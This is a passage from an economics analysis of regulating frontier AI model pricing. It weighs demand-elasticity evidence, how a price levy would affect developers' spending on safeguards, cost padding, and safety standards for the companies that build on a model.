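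A regulator could learn more by comparing one model's price before and after its developer changes the safeguards. If a unit costs $2 before safeguards and the overhead drops from 23.7% to 1%, unit cost falls by about 45 cents and an unregulated price falls by about 23 cents. The regulator would have to know when the change happened and that nothing else changed with it. Developers tend to improve several things together, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they moved to newer classifier models and faster software. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, the regulator would need separate records of the computing they use, and it could work out their computing cost from those records without looking at the price.

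## Applying the test to the market for frontier models

A levy that reveals little about safety could still be worth charging if it made the market work better for buyers. Demand is the only input to Wei and Zou's test that a regulator can try to measure. The calculations below use the pass-through rule for uniformly distributed costs, under which the regulator charges no levy if pass-through is at least 2 − α.

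### How buyers respond to price

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to hundreds of AI models and can switch between them easily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's public records alongside data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Estimating how demand responds to price requires the same model to be on sale at several prices. Closed models rarely meet this requirement because every host charges about the same as the developer. The estimate therefore uses open-weight models, which any company with enough hardware can download and sell access to. It compares hosts selling the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between hosts and for changes in their speed. Across 32,539 daily observations, a 1% higher price was associated with about 1.11% fewer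 tokens sold. The standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.5%.

That figure describes competition between hosts of the same model. A frontier developer doesn't face that competition, because it controls who may sell its model and at what price. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be "substantially smaller". Some of the response they measured comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses the host for many requests partly by price. The 2026 journal version of the paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract no longer includes an elasticity.

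Two later studies compare different models, which is closer to what a regulator needs. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that a given model's price hardly ever changes. Such changes made up only 0.02% of the variation in prices, so Lisk grouped each company's models into three tiers and followed the average price that buyers paid in each. The estimated elasticity is 0.78 if OpenRouter's sales are half of the relevant market and 1.10 if they are two-thirds. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated the elasticity at about 0.7 by comparing models of similar capability, and at 0.87 by following sales after a change in list price, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 1.49 for the second estimate.

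An elasticity below 1 doesn't fit a monopolist that maximises profit. At 0.78, a 10% price rise reduces the quantity sold by about 7%, so the developer's revenue rises while its costs fall, and it should keep raising the price. Either these estimates are too low or developers charge less than they could. Zhang and colleagues give one reason an estimate could be too low. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, buyers will seem less sensitive to price than they are.

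### The GPT-5.6 discounts

The response to a large discount in the summer of 2026 seems at first to suggest that buyers are much more sensitive to price. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on 9 July. It sold Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August, and on 30 July it cut Terra's list price by 20% and Luna's by 80%. Together, the offer and the list-price cuts made Terra 60% cheaper and Luna 90% cheaper. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use during the offer was 5.6 times its earlier average for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna.

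Terra's price fell by a factor of 2.5 and its use grew by a factor of 5.6, so its elasticity was about 1.9 (ln 5.6 / ln 2.5). Luna's, calculated the same way, was only 1.1. If Luna's buyers had responded as strongly as Terra's, Luna's use would have grown about 76-fold.

Neither figure is a clean measurement. The earlier average covers the models' first weeks on sale, when use of a new model normally climbs whatever its price. Placement may also have affected use, since OpenRouter lists OpenAI's models first on *Discounted AI Model Prices*, the page where it advertises current offers. When the half-price offer ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their combined use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the offer. Taken at face value, that would mean buyers want more tokens when tokens cost more. OpenRouter infers that the customers who stayed were far larger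 than the typical customer who tried the discount.

New use is also hard to separate from switching. Terra and Luna's share of the platform's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while rival companies' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and that of OpenAI's other models by 1.9. But rivals' volume did not fall. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, so total traffic must have grown by roughly 10 to 15%, and rivals' traffic by perhaps 3 to 8%.

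OpenAI's net gain came entirely from switching if rivals would have grown about 7 percentage points more without the discounts, and entirely from new use if they would have grown no faster. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, traffic on OpenRouter grew about 7% a week on average between February 2024 and October 2026, so the gain would be fully accounted for if rivals lost just one week of growth. OpenRouter attributes most of the increase to new tokens and to share taken from competitors, but does not say how much came from each. In Wei and Zou's model, every extra sale is a new trade because the developer has no rivals. A regulator that counted switching as new trade would overstate what a lower price achieves.

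Simple before-and-after comparisons can be even more misleading. Vercel, which runs a similar service, reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that spending rose 37% in July while the average price per token fell 13.6%, so volume rose by about 59%. Attributing all of that growth to the lower price would imply an elasticity above 3, but use was already growing fast, and the average price also falls when buyers move to cheaper models.

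### The test with constant elasticity

If the elasticity η is the same at every price, it is the only fact about demand needed for the test. As before, a levy helps only if η is above 2 at α = 0 and above 3 at α = 0.5. The table lists the estimates of η, along with the markup that a profit-maximising developer would charge, which is 1/η of the price. One estimate comes indirectly from Zhang and colleagues' data, since their median gross margin of 73% would be the most profitable markup at an elasticity of 1.37.

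| Evidence | Elasticity | Pass-through | Markup as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, similar models | 0.7 | No most profitable price | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, list-price changes | 0.87 | No most profitable price | – |
| Lisk, higher estimate | 1.10 | 11 | 91% |
| Demirer and colleagues | 1.11 | 10 | 90% |
| OpenRouter, Luna | 1.14 | 8 | 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues, from margins | 1.37 | 3.7 | 73% |
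| OpenRouter, Terra | 1.88 | 2.1 | 53% |

None of the elasticities reaches 2. If demand has this shape, even a regulator that gives profit no weight should leave the developer alone.

But a pass-through of 11 is hard to believe. It means a developer whose costs rise by $1 per million tokens raises its price by $11. The figure comes from assuming that buyers respond to a given percentage price increase in the same way at any price. Wei and Zou have to adjust the demand curve slightly before they can use it, because their model requires a price at which nobody buys.

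### Same elasticity, opposite answer

Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and the price elasticity of demand is 1.1 at that price. Its most profitable markup is $9.09, which implies a unit cost of 91 cents. The next table compares three demand curves that fit these figures. In the middle one, half of the sales at $10 go to buyers whose purchases fall at a rate of 16% for each extra dollar, and half go to buyers whose purchases fall at a rate of 6%.

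| Demand curve | Sales left at $11 | Sales left at $20 | Pass-through at $10 | Regulators that gain from a levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89% | 0% | 0.5 | All |
| Two groups of buyers | 90% | 38% | 1.3 | At least those with α below 0.74 |
| Constant elasticity | 90% | 47% | 11 | None |

After a 10% price rise, sales on the three curves differ by about one percentage point, which a regulator could easily miss. The curves separate clearly only when the price nearly doubles, and developers seldom raise the price of an existing model.

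The published studies don't establish the shape of the demand curve, because they assume one. Demirer and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms of price and quantity, which makes elasticity constant. Zhang and colleagues use a formula in which buyers become somewhat more sensitive to price as a developer raises its price and loses market share. They put a leading company's share at 27%. With that share and an elasticity of 1.37, their formula gives a pass-through of about 1.6, and a levy would help regulators with α below about 0.4. If elasticity is instead constant at 1.37, pass-through is 3.7 and a levy would help no regulator.

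The limited evidence about buyers suggests that the demand curve is not linear. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes businesses that will pay high prices for critical work and hobbyists who switch to whatever is cheap. When the price rises, the more price-sensitive buyers leave first, so those who remain are less sensitive on average. That raises pass-through, as in the two-group example, where each group on its own would have a pass-through of 1.

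Open-weight models could have the opposite effect. They cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, according to Demirer and colleagues, so many buyers might leave closed models at the same time if the price gap grew too wide. Lisk found little switching between open and closed models, but that finding covers only the price gaps that existed at the time.

### Looking for pass-through directly

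A regulator would not have to guess the shape of demand if it could see how prices respond to costs. No published study appears to have measured this for a frontier developer. The nearest thing to evidence is OpenAI's account of its July price cuts, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The company reports that improvements to its low-level software had helped cut the cost of serving its model by 20%, and says it is passing its efficiency gains on to customers. It cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80%, and left Sol's unchanged.

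The pass-through estimates for these cuts assume that each model had the median gross margin of 73% and that its unit cost fell by 20%. Terra's price for output, the text a model generates, fell from $15 to $12 per million tokens, while its cost would have fallen by 81 cents, a pass-through of 3.7. Luna's output price fell from $6 to $1.20, and its cost would have fallen by 32 cents, a pass-through of about 15. Sol's pass-through was zero.

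The assumptions also can't all be right, because they imply that Luna's unit cost is about $1.30 after the saving, which would mean OpenAI is selling it at a loss. Luna may have had a much higher margin or a much bigger saving than the others. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions another influence, pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If OpenAI was partly responding to competitors, the price cut wasn't only a response to its costs.

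Waiting for more price changes would be slow. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the list price of a closed model changes in only 4.8% of the months it is on sale. Buyers get cheaper capability mostly because developers release new models, and a new model changes both the product and its cost. Even a large fall in cost may not show up in a new model's launch price. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices, and outsiders don't know how their costs compared.

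The regulator could measure pass-through itself by imposing a small flat charge per token. The charge acts like a rise in unit cost, so pass-through is the change in the buyer's price divided by the charge. The regulator would have to wait until the developer next revised its prices. A developer that understood the purpose of the charge could also raise its price by more than was profitable in the short run, to make a permanent levy look unwise.

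### High markups and operating losses

The test also assumes that developers already charge the most profitable price. The 73% gross margin isn't evidence for this, because the elasticity of 1.37 in the table was calculated by assuming it. An independent elasticity estimate of 1.1 would imply a profit-maximising markup of 91%, well above the median. An estimate below 1 would rule out profit-maximising pricing.

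Slow switching explains part of the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers take five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment, so a study of the first few weeks after a price change will underestimate the response. But their estimate of 0.87 allows for this delay and is still below 1. Developers may also be holding prices down to win customers. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets the common practice of charging the same rate for every token as a sign that providers put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, part of the trade that a levy is meant to recover is already taking place, and the test overstates what the levy could add.

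Anthropic could have a high markup despite its operating loss, because the markup depends only on the costs that grow with each unit sold. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. With a markup of 73%, Anthropic would have spent $4.6 billion of this on serving customers and $13 billion on everything else, such as research, training and staff. With a markup of 91%, it would have spent $1.5 billion on serving customers and $16 billion on everything else.

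Developers can charge high markups and still lose money as long as they have to keep replacing their models. Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier model loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rivals. They calculate that, at a gross margin of 60%, a model that cost $1 billion to train must be earning revenue at a rate of roughly $3 billion a year within a month of launch to pay for its training.

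Anthropic mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. If it used that capacity to answer customers' requests, its unit cost rose and its markup was lower than usual that quarter. If it used the capacity for training, only its fixed cost rose. The increase seems to have surprised the company, which in August still expected the quarter to be profitable, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). A regulator that had fixed its levy schedule over the summer would have based it on costs that were soon out of date.

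Anthropic stayed in the market while making losses because its investors expect later profits, whereas a loss-making developer in Wei and Zou's model leaves. A regulator therefore can't tell from one quarter's accounts how large a levy would drive a developer out.

### Many prices and no price

Even with the right demand curve, the regulator would need to decide which price to base the levy on. From 30 July, OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for the text a customer sends to Terra and $12 for the text Terra produces. Luna cost a tenth as much. Sol cost twice its usual rate in a faster mode. Many companies also set separate rates for text that a customer reuses. If the regulator takes an average of these prices weighted by use, the average can change when customers use the models differently, even if the developer hasn't changed any of its prices.

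With a subscription, the price of a token depends on how much the subscriber uses. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses 1 million tokens pays $20 per million, while someone who uses 20 million pays $1 per million. A levy that starts at $10 per million would apply to the first customer and not to the second, though both bought the same plan. The regulator could instead divide the fee by the number of tokens the plan allows, but the developer could then halve its measured price by doubling the allowance, knowing that most subscribers would never use the extra tokens. A subscription fee can also stay the same while the price per token changes. In July, OpenAI left its subscription fees alone but made Terra and Luna use up less of each subscriber's allowance.

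Access fees can also remove the problem that the levy is meant to solve. In the dollar example, suppose all buyers are alike and the developer's unit cost is $2. It can charge $2 per unit and collect the buyers' entire gain, $32 million a month, through an access fee. That is twice the $16 million it would earn by charging $6 per unit. Buyers take 8 million units, the efficient quantity, so a regulator with α = 1 has nothing to correct. A regulator with α = 0 would object strongly, since buyers keep none of the benefit, but the developer would owe nothing under a levy based on the unit price.

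Free tiers raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI gives free users access to Terra, and a levy that starts above a benchmark price would exempt those tokens. If the regulator averages free and paid use, a developer that sells a million tokens for $16 can bring its average price down to $8 by giving away another million, perhaps from a model that costs much less to run. If the regulator counts only paid use, it ignores the customers who pay the least.

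Large customers often negotiate discounts that never appear on a price list. Anthropic has told investors that at least 6,000 customers spend $100,000 or more a year, according to the story Willison summarises. To base a levy on what such customers pay, the regulator would need their contracts. It would also have to track temporary promotions, some with discounts as large as 90%, which OpenRouter warns can start and end without notice.

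The developer defines what a token is. If it changed its software to split the same text into twice as many tokens, it could halve its price per token and still charge customers the same amount. The price of a finished task would be harder to manipulate and closer to what buyers care about. OpenAI uses that measure when it says Luna does work comparable to that of year-old frontier models for about 6% of the cost per task. But the regulator would have to decide what counts as a task, and a price based on one set of tasks could be badly wrong for a customer with different work.

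## What the levy does to the level of safety

Wei and Zou treat a developer's unit cost as given, like the price it pays for electricity. But a frontier developer decides part of its unit cost when it chooses how large a classifier to run and how many flagged conversations its staff review. When a levy makes it expensive to charge high prices, the developer can lower its price by spending less on these safeguards.

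Let the developer choose a level of safety, s, and suppose that one unit of the product costs

c = c₀ + θ × s

Here c₀ is the cost of everything the product needs to work, and θ is the cost of one more unit of safety. The regulator knows c₀, but only the developer knows θ. Wei and Zou do not study this case, so the results below are illustrations built on their model. These results depend mainly on who can see s.

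### Safety that nobody can see

With a levy schedule τ and a fixed cost k, the developer earns

(p − c₀ − θs) × D(p + τ(p)) − k

If neither buyers nor the regulator can observe s, sales do not depend on it. Raising s by one unit would add θ to the cost of each unit sold and bring in no revenue, so the developer sets s to zero, whatever its θ and whatever the levy. Every type then has a unit cost of c₀ and posts the same price, so the regulator can work out the unit cost from the price but cannot infer θ.

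In practice, developers do pay for safeguards that customers can't inspect. They may want to prevent harm for its own sake, or they may fear lawsuits. Suppose these motives make safety worth w(s) to the developer on each unit it sells. It then chooses the level at which w′(s) = θ. The levy does not appear in this condition because the developer doesn't have to recover its safety spending through its price. The price would again depend on θ, but the regulator would have to know w(s) to work out θ.

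### Safety that buyers pay for

Business customers can test some safeguards themselves, and may pay more for a model that won't embarrass them. Suppose buyers see s and value it at v(s) per unit. A product with safety s and a buyer's price of b then sells as well as one with no safety at a price of b − v(s), and the developer earns

(p − c₀ − θs) × D(p + τ(p) − v(s)) − k

At the most profitable choice, a small change in either s or p leaves profit unchanged. Write τ′ for the slope of the levy, the amount by which it rises when the developer adds a dollar to its own price, and D′ for the slope of demand. The two conditions are

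θ × D = −(p − c) × D′ × v′(s)

D = −(p − c) × D′ × (1 + τ′)

Dividing one by the other gives

v′(s) = θ × (1 + τ′)

Suppose the developer adds safety that costs it $1 per unit and raises its price by $1 to keep its margin. The levy rises by τ′ dollars, so buyers pay 1 + τ′ dollars more. The developer keeps its sales only if the extra safety is worth that much to buyers. With no levy, it adds safety until another dollar spent on it is worth exactly a dollar to buyers. A levy with a slope of 1 doubles the effective cost of safety, and a slope of 3 quadruples it.

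Those are the slopes of the best levies in the linear example, for a regulator that counts profit in full and for one that gives it no weight. With a welfare weight of α on profit, the effective cost is 4 − 2α times the true cost. The regulator that gives profit the least weight therefore discourages safety the most. It might choose a flatter levy if it foresaw this effect, but any levy that rises with the price discourages safety to some extent.

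How far safety falls depends on v. If v(s) = 2√s, then v′(s) = 1/√s and the developer chooses s = 1/[θ(1 + τ′)]², so safety falls to a quarter of its level without the levy when τ′ = 1 and to a sixteenth when τ′ = 3. The table shows the results for a developer with c₀ = $3 and θ = $1 when demand is (10 − b + 2√s) million units a month.

| | No levy | $1 for each dollar above $4 | $3 for each dollar above $4 |
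|---|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Safety spending per unit | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.06 |
| Developer's price | $8.00 | $5.38 | $4.34 |
| Buyer's price | $8.00 | $6.75 | $5.38 |
| Units sold | 4.0m | 4.25m | 5.1m |

The steeper levy reduces safety by 94%, which is a failure for a regulator that introduced it because it was worried about safety. The levy also cuts the buyer's price by a third and raises sales by more than a quarter, so a regulator that watched only prices and sales would think it a great success. Buyers gain by their own valuation, since they lose safety worth $1.50 a unit to them but save about $2.60.

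Safety falls by less if the value of extra safety declines faster as safety rises. With v(s) = 4 − 1/s, which makes a product without safeguards unsaleable, a slope of 3 cuts safety by half.

Developers that pay no levy can cut safety as well. A developer held at the benchmark price can't charge more for a safer product without starting to pay the levy, so it chooses a safety level at which v′(s) lies between θ and θ(1 + τ′). Under a hard price cap, v′(s) has no such upper limit, because the developer can't raise its price at all. If a cap of $6 replaced the levy in the table, safety would fall from 1 to about 0.29.

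The slope that lets a levy screen developers also makes safety more expensive to sell. A flat charge per unit has a slope of zero, so it does not change the level of safety, but it does not screen developers either. A percentage tax has a small slope. Under the 3% version of the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, the slope is about 0.03, and with v(s) = 2√s the level of safety would fall by about 6%.

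The price is also a poor guide to θ. With no levy and v(s) = 2√s, a developer with a θ of $1 charges $8, and one with a θ of $2 charges $7.25. Safety is more expensive for the second developer, but it buys so much less that its unit cost is lower. Under the levy with a slope of 1, the first developer still provides four times as much safety as the second, and it pays a levy of $1.38 a unit, compared with $1.19 for the second. With v(s) = 4 − 1/s and no levy, developers charge $8.50 whatever their θ. A regulator that knew v could tell these developers apart by their sales.

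In this example, an unregulated developer provides exactly as much safety as its buyers would want if it were sold at cost, because all buyers value safety equally. A monopolist whose buyers differ in how much they value safety may provide less. Schlom, who studies how to regulate such a monopolist through its prices, starts from the result that without regulation every buyer gets too little quality, and the shortfall is largest for those who value quality least. If safety works the same way, the levy reduces safety that is already too low.

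### A standard that the regulator enforces

Now suppose the regulator sets a safety standard, s̄, and can check that the developer meets it. Unit cost is then c₀ + θs̄, and the developer can no longer change it by choosing a different s. The regulator's beliefs about θ imply a distribution F of unit cost, and Wei and Zou's results apply again. If c₀ is $2 and s̄ is 1, an unregulated developer that charges $6.50 in the original dollar example has a unit cost of $3, so its θ is $1.

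That figure is the cost of safety. The regulator already knew the level of safety, because it had to check it to enforce the standard. Screening by price works only if somebody has already inspected the safeguards, although its appeal was that it seemed to spare the regulator that work.

Knowing θ could still help the regulator decide whether to tighten the standard. A developer that expected this would have a reason to hide a low θ, just as a low-cost developer hides its cost from a regulator that might cut its price. The regulator would therefore have to commit to the standard as well as the levy.

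The levy also makes safety depend more on the minimum standard. Suppose the minimum is 1/2. With no levy, the developer in the table provides 1, so the minimum has no effect. With a levy of slope 1, it would prefer to provide 1/4 but must provide 1/2, so the minimum, which was meant as a backstop, now sets the level.

Without a levy, the developer gains nothing by evading a standard of 1 when buyers can see the difference, because it would choose that level anyway. But under a levy with a slope of 1, it earns $8 million a month if it complies and about $9 million if it cuts safety to 1/4. With a slope of 3, it earns $4 million if it complies and $6.6 million if it cuts safety to 1/16. A regulator that adds a levy to an existing standard should therefore expect to spend more on enforcement.

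### Deducting safety spending from the price

The regulator could instead charge the levy on the price minus what the developer spends on safety per unit. A developer that charges $6 a unit and spends $1 a unit on safeguards would then pay the levy due at a price of $5. The regulator would still pay nothing, because the deduction can reduce the levy to zero but not below it.

If the regulator can verify the spending, this works very well. Write m for the developer's price minus its safety spending. Its profit before fixed costs becomes

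(m − c₀) × D(m + τ(m) + θs − v(s))

For any m, the developer now sells most by choosing the safety level that maximizes v(s) − θs. That level satisfies v′(s) = θ, which no longer includes the slope of the levy. In the example with a slope of 3, safety rises from 1/16 back to 1 and the buyer's price is $6.50. Buyers, the developer and the treasury all do better than under the same levy without the deduction.

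However, the developer now has less reason to reduce the cost of safety. With a full deduction, it keeps only 1/(1 + τ′) of each dollar it saves on a unit's safeguards, because lower spending also means a smaller deduction. At a slope of 3, it keeps 25 cents, whereas it would keep the whole dollar without a deduction. The classifier improvements that saved about 45 cents on a $2 unit in the earlier example would then be worth only 11 cents to the developer, which might not cover the cost of the research behind them.

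Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, analysed a similar conflict, in which the regulator observes what the firm spends but can't tell how much of that is unavoidable and how much comes from a lack of effort to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe the result as a trade-off between getting the firm to reveal its information and getting it to produce efficiently. In the best scheme, the firm and the regulator share cost overruns in a fixed proportion.

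The same idea suggests a partial deduction. If the developer can deduct half its safety spending and the slope is 3, the effective cost of safety is 2.5 times the true cost, instead of 4 times with no deduction. The developer keeps 62.5 cents of each dollar it saves. A larger deductible share brings more safety but gives the developer less reason to look for cheaper ways to provide it.

All this assumes that the regulator sees the true cost. Bougheas and Worrall (2001) point out in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* that the firm in Laffont and Tirole's standard model has no reason to inflate its costs because the regulator monitors them perfectly. A frontier developer that could deduct safety spending would have a strong reason to relabel other spending as safety.

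If the developer relabels a dollar of its computing costs as safety spending, it can raise its own price by τ′/(1 + τ′) without changing what buyers pay, because the levy falls by the same amount. It would therefore spend up to 50 cents on accountants and lawyers to relabel a dollar when the slope τ′ is 1, and up to 75 cents when it is 3. If relabelling is free, the developer in the table can call its entire $4 unit cost safety spending. It then charges $8, as it would with no levy, and owes nothing.

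Firms have relabelled costs in simpler businesses than AI development. Bougheas and Worrall describe a 1989 case in which the United States government recovered $200 million from the defence contractor Sundstrand, which had mixed commercial costs with government ones. In 1985 a grand jury indicted General Electric on charges of falsifying claims for work on a nuclear warhead system, partly by exaggerating entries on employees' time cards. An AI developer's time cards would be harder to judge, because an engineer may spend a morning making a model follow instructions more reliably, which makes it both more useful and less likely to help with something dangerous.

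Developers can also pad their costs by spending real money on things that are only nominally for safety. At a slope of 3, a fully deductible dollar costs the developer 25 cents, so it will spend that dollar on anything it can call a safeguard that is worth more than 25 cents to it. In Bougheas and Worrall's model, the regulator sees the total cost but can't separate the padding from the rest. Eliminating padding would mean leaving more profit to low-cost firms, so the best contract still allows some, and high-cost firms pad the most.

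Laffont and Tirole (1992), in *Cost Padding, Auditing and Collusion*, reach the stricter conclusion that without audits, a regulator has to use fixed-price contracts, under which the firm's payment does not depend on the costs it reports. The levy would then allow no deduction, so the developer would again face the full effective cost of safety.

The regulator could instead allow a standard amount for each unit of safety, whatever the developer spent. If the allowance is a, the developer chooses the level at which

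v′(s) = θ + (θ − a) × τ′

The developer provides the right amount of safety for its buyers if a equals θ, too much if its safety is cheaper than the regulator assumed, and too little if it is more expensive. It keeps everything it saves by making safety cheaper, and it gains nothing by relabelling. But the regulator has to measure s, so it needs the same inspection that a safety standard requires.

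### Firms that control part of the outcome

A regulator that can measure safety may do better to control it directly and leave the price to the developer. Xia (2025) studies such an arrangement in *Regulating Monopoly Quality without Transfers*. As Zou describes it, the regulator cannot tax or subsidise the firm, but decides which quality levels the firm may sell and how much of the market it must cover. The firm sets its own prices and product range within those rules. For AI, this would mean a safety standard and an obligation to serve. The regulator would still have to observe the quality that customers receive.

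Often the regulator can observe only the equipment. New York City's 2021 agreement with Verizon required the company to make its cable service available to 500,000 more homes, but set no minimum number of subscribers. Zou asks what a regulator can achieve when it controls how much capacity a firm installs but not how much the firm uses, as in this case.

Suppose that in the original dollar example the developer must install servers at $2 per unit of monthly capacity, and that running them costs another $2 per unit sold. Left alone, it treats its cost as $4, so it installs 3 million units of capacity and charges $7. Once it has paid for the servers, only the running cost matters. If the regulator makes it install 4 million units, it uses them all and charges $6. If the regulator demands 5 million, it still sells 4 million and leaves the rest idle. (Zou assumes that each extra unit of capacity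 costs more to install than the last, which this example ignores.)

Zou gives conditions under which a single minimum capacity requirement is the best policy. Low-cost firms install more than the minimum, firms in the middle install the minimum and use all of it, and high-cost firms knowingly install capacity they will not fully use. This waste can be worthwhile because even high-cost firms supply more than they would without regulation. The regulator cannot exempt them because other firms would then claim the exemption.

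The parallel rule for safety would require a developer to install monitoring systems, but an equipment rule can do much less for hidden safety than for cable connections. Zou's firm has a reason to use its capacity, since it can sell what it produces. A developer gains nothing by running a safeguard that no buyer can see, so it might install the system and switch most of it off. The regulator would need operating records to find out how much the developer uses its safeguards.

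*Optimal monopoly regulation with flexible investments* (Krähmer, 2025) studies an earlier decision, the firm's secret investment in lowering its costs. The firm then learns privately how well the investment worked. Its investment determines how likely each cost is, so the regulator can no longer take the cost distribution F as given. In Laffont and Tirole's framework, by contrast, the regulator observes the cost that results from the firm's efforts.

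In Krähmer's model, the regulator commits in advance to a menu of quantities and payments. If the marginal cost of investing is constant, the regulator can achieve the fully efficient outcome even though it sees neither the investment nor the result. If the marginal cost rises, the firm earns a surplus on its earlier investments, and some inefficiency in investment or production remains. For many kinds of investment cost, a short menu is enough, and sometimes the best policy is a single fixed price.

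Krähmer's scheme pays the firm, so a regulator limited to levies can't copy it. But his question matters for the levy too. Cutting unit cost by a dollar saves a developer a dollar on each of the q units it currently sells, so a levy that changes sales also changes the reward for cutting costs. In the normalised linear example with α = 0, the levy lowers sales from 0.30 to 0.16 for a developer with a cost of 0.4 and raises them from 0.45 to 0.70 for a developer with a cost of 0.1. This roughly halves the reward for a small saving at the higher cost and increases it by about half at the lower one. After a few years, the distribution of costs may be quite different from the one the regulator used to set the schedule. A levy on price also rewards a developer for leaving out a classifier in the same way as for making it cheaper, unless buyers or the regulator notice that it is missing.

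### Rules for the companies that build on the model

Frontier developers sell much of their output to other companies, which adapt a general model for uses such as customer service or medical advice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that setting a safety standard for those companies can make the final product less safe. A regulator might still prefer to set the standard for them because they know how customers will use the product.

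In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings the technology to a safety level x at a cost of x². A specialist company then raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)². The product earns revenue equal to y, which the two divide in shares they agreed on before either invested. Suppose each gets half. Without regulation, the developer provides 1/4, the specialist adds 1/4, and the product reaches a safety level of 1/2. Each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

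Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the product already achieves. If the developer provides nothing, the specialist will supply all 0.49 itself, because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer earns 0.245 while providing nothing, and safety falls to 0.49. With the same numbers, a minimum of 0.38 lowers safety further, to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both companies something, some minimum below the unregulated level lowers safety.

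Standards for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company benefits when the other invests, but neither can on its own credibly promise to invest more, so both gain from enforced standards that require it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find the backfiring effect. In its setup, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing companies. These companies lose money when the AI causes an accident, and both they and the developer can reduce the risk by paying for more safety training. A safety minimum below the level the market already provides changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety if the companies keep using the AI.

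The results differ partly because of how the buying companies respond when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist's costs depend only on what it adds. Without regulation it adds 1/4 however much the developer has provided, so any cut by the developer makes the final product less safe and reduces the developer's revenue. A safety minimum for the specialist removes that loss of revenue, because the specialist must make up the difference.

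The companies in Tsoy's model have a target for total safety and make up any shortfall even without regulation. If the target is 100, they add 40 when the developer supplies 60 and 70 when it supplies 30. A minimum of 90 therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to leave the work to them.

The two models also differ in the timing of payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has already secured its share of revenue when it decides to do less on safety. In Tsoy's, the companies negotiate their access fees after the developer has invested, so they pay less for a model that will need more work. A developer that sells at list prices to thousands of small customers seems closer to Laufer and colleagues' model, while one that negotiates large contracts seems closer to Tsoy's. Tsoy's analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it offers little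 reassurance about the dangers that set frontier models apart.

Even in Tsoy's model, the developer may invest too little in safety because the fees do not fully reward it for the benefits its work brings to the companies. Tsoy considers subsidising this investment as one remedy, partly from taxes on the companies involved, but a regulator bound by the no-subsidy constraint can't do that. The developer also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the token, since a charge per token makes its customers use less. A levy on high token prices could therefore increase safety investment a little by leading developers to switch to subscriptions to avoid the levy.

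The two models also imply different effects on the finished product if a rising levy leads the developer to cut safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model with an unregulated specialist, the product loses all the safety the developer cut. In Tsoy's model, the companies make up the whole reduction, provided they were already adding some safety and can supply the kind that is missing. For example, a customer-service company can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't secure the developer's servers against theft of the AI model.

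## Harm to third parties and levies on risk

The regulators discussed so far all want the developer to sell more. Baron and Myerson's regulator pays for extra output, while Wei and Zou's cannot pay and instead uses a levy to push prices down. Neither counts harm to third parties, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack using the developer's AI model. A regulator that does count this harm may want the developer to sell less, and it can achieve that without a subsidy.

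### When the ban on subsidies stops mattering

Suppose each unit sold does harm worth h to outsiders, whichever developer supplies it, and the regulator knows h. Wei and Zou do not consider this case, so what follows is a calculation on their linear example, with demand P(q) = 1 − q, no fixed cost, and every unit cost from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the regulator could use both levies and subsidies, it would add the harm to the buyer's price, which becomes

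(2 − α)c + h

Developers with costs up to c̄ = (1 − h)/(2 − α) stay in the market. A developer's information rent again comes to (c̄ − c)/2 per unit, so it keeps (c + c̄)/2 on each unit it sells. The levy is the gap between what buyers pay and what the developer keeps:

(2 − α)c + h − (c + c̄)/2

The gap grows with c, so if any developer needs a subsidy, the one with zero cost does. Its levy is h − c̄/2, which is at least zero when

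h ≥ 1/(5 − 2α)

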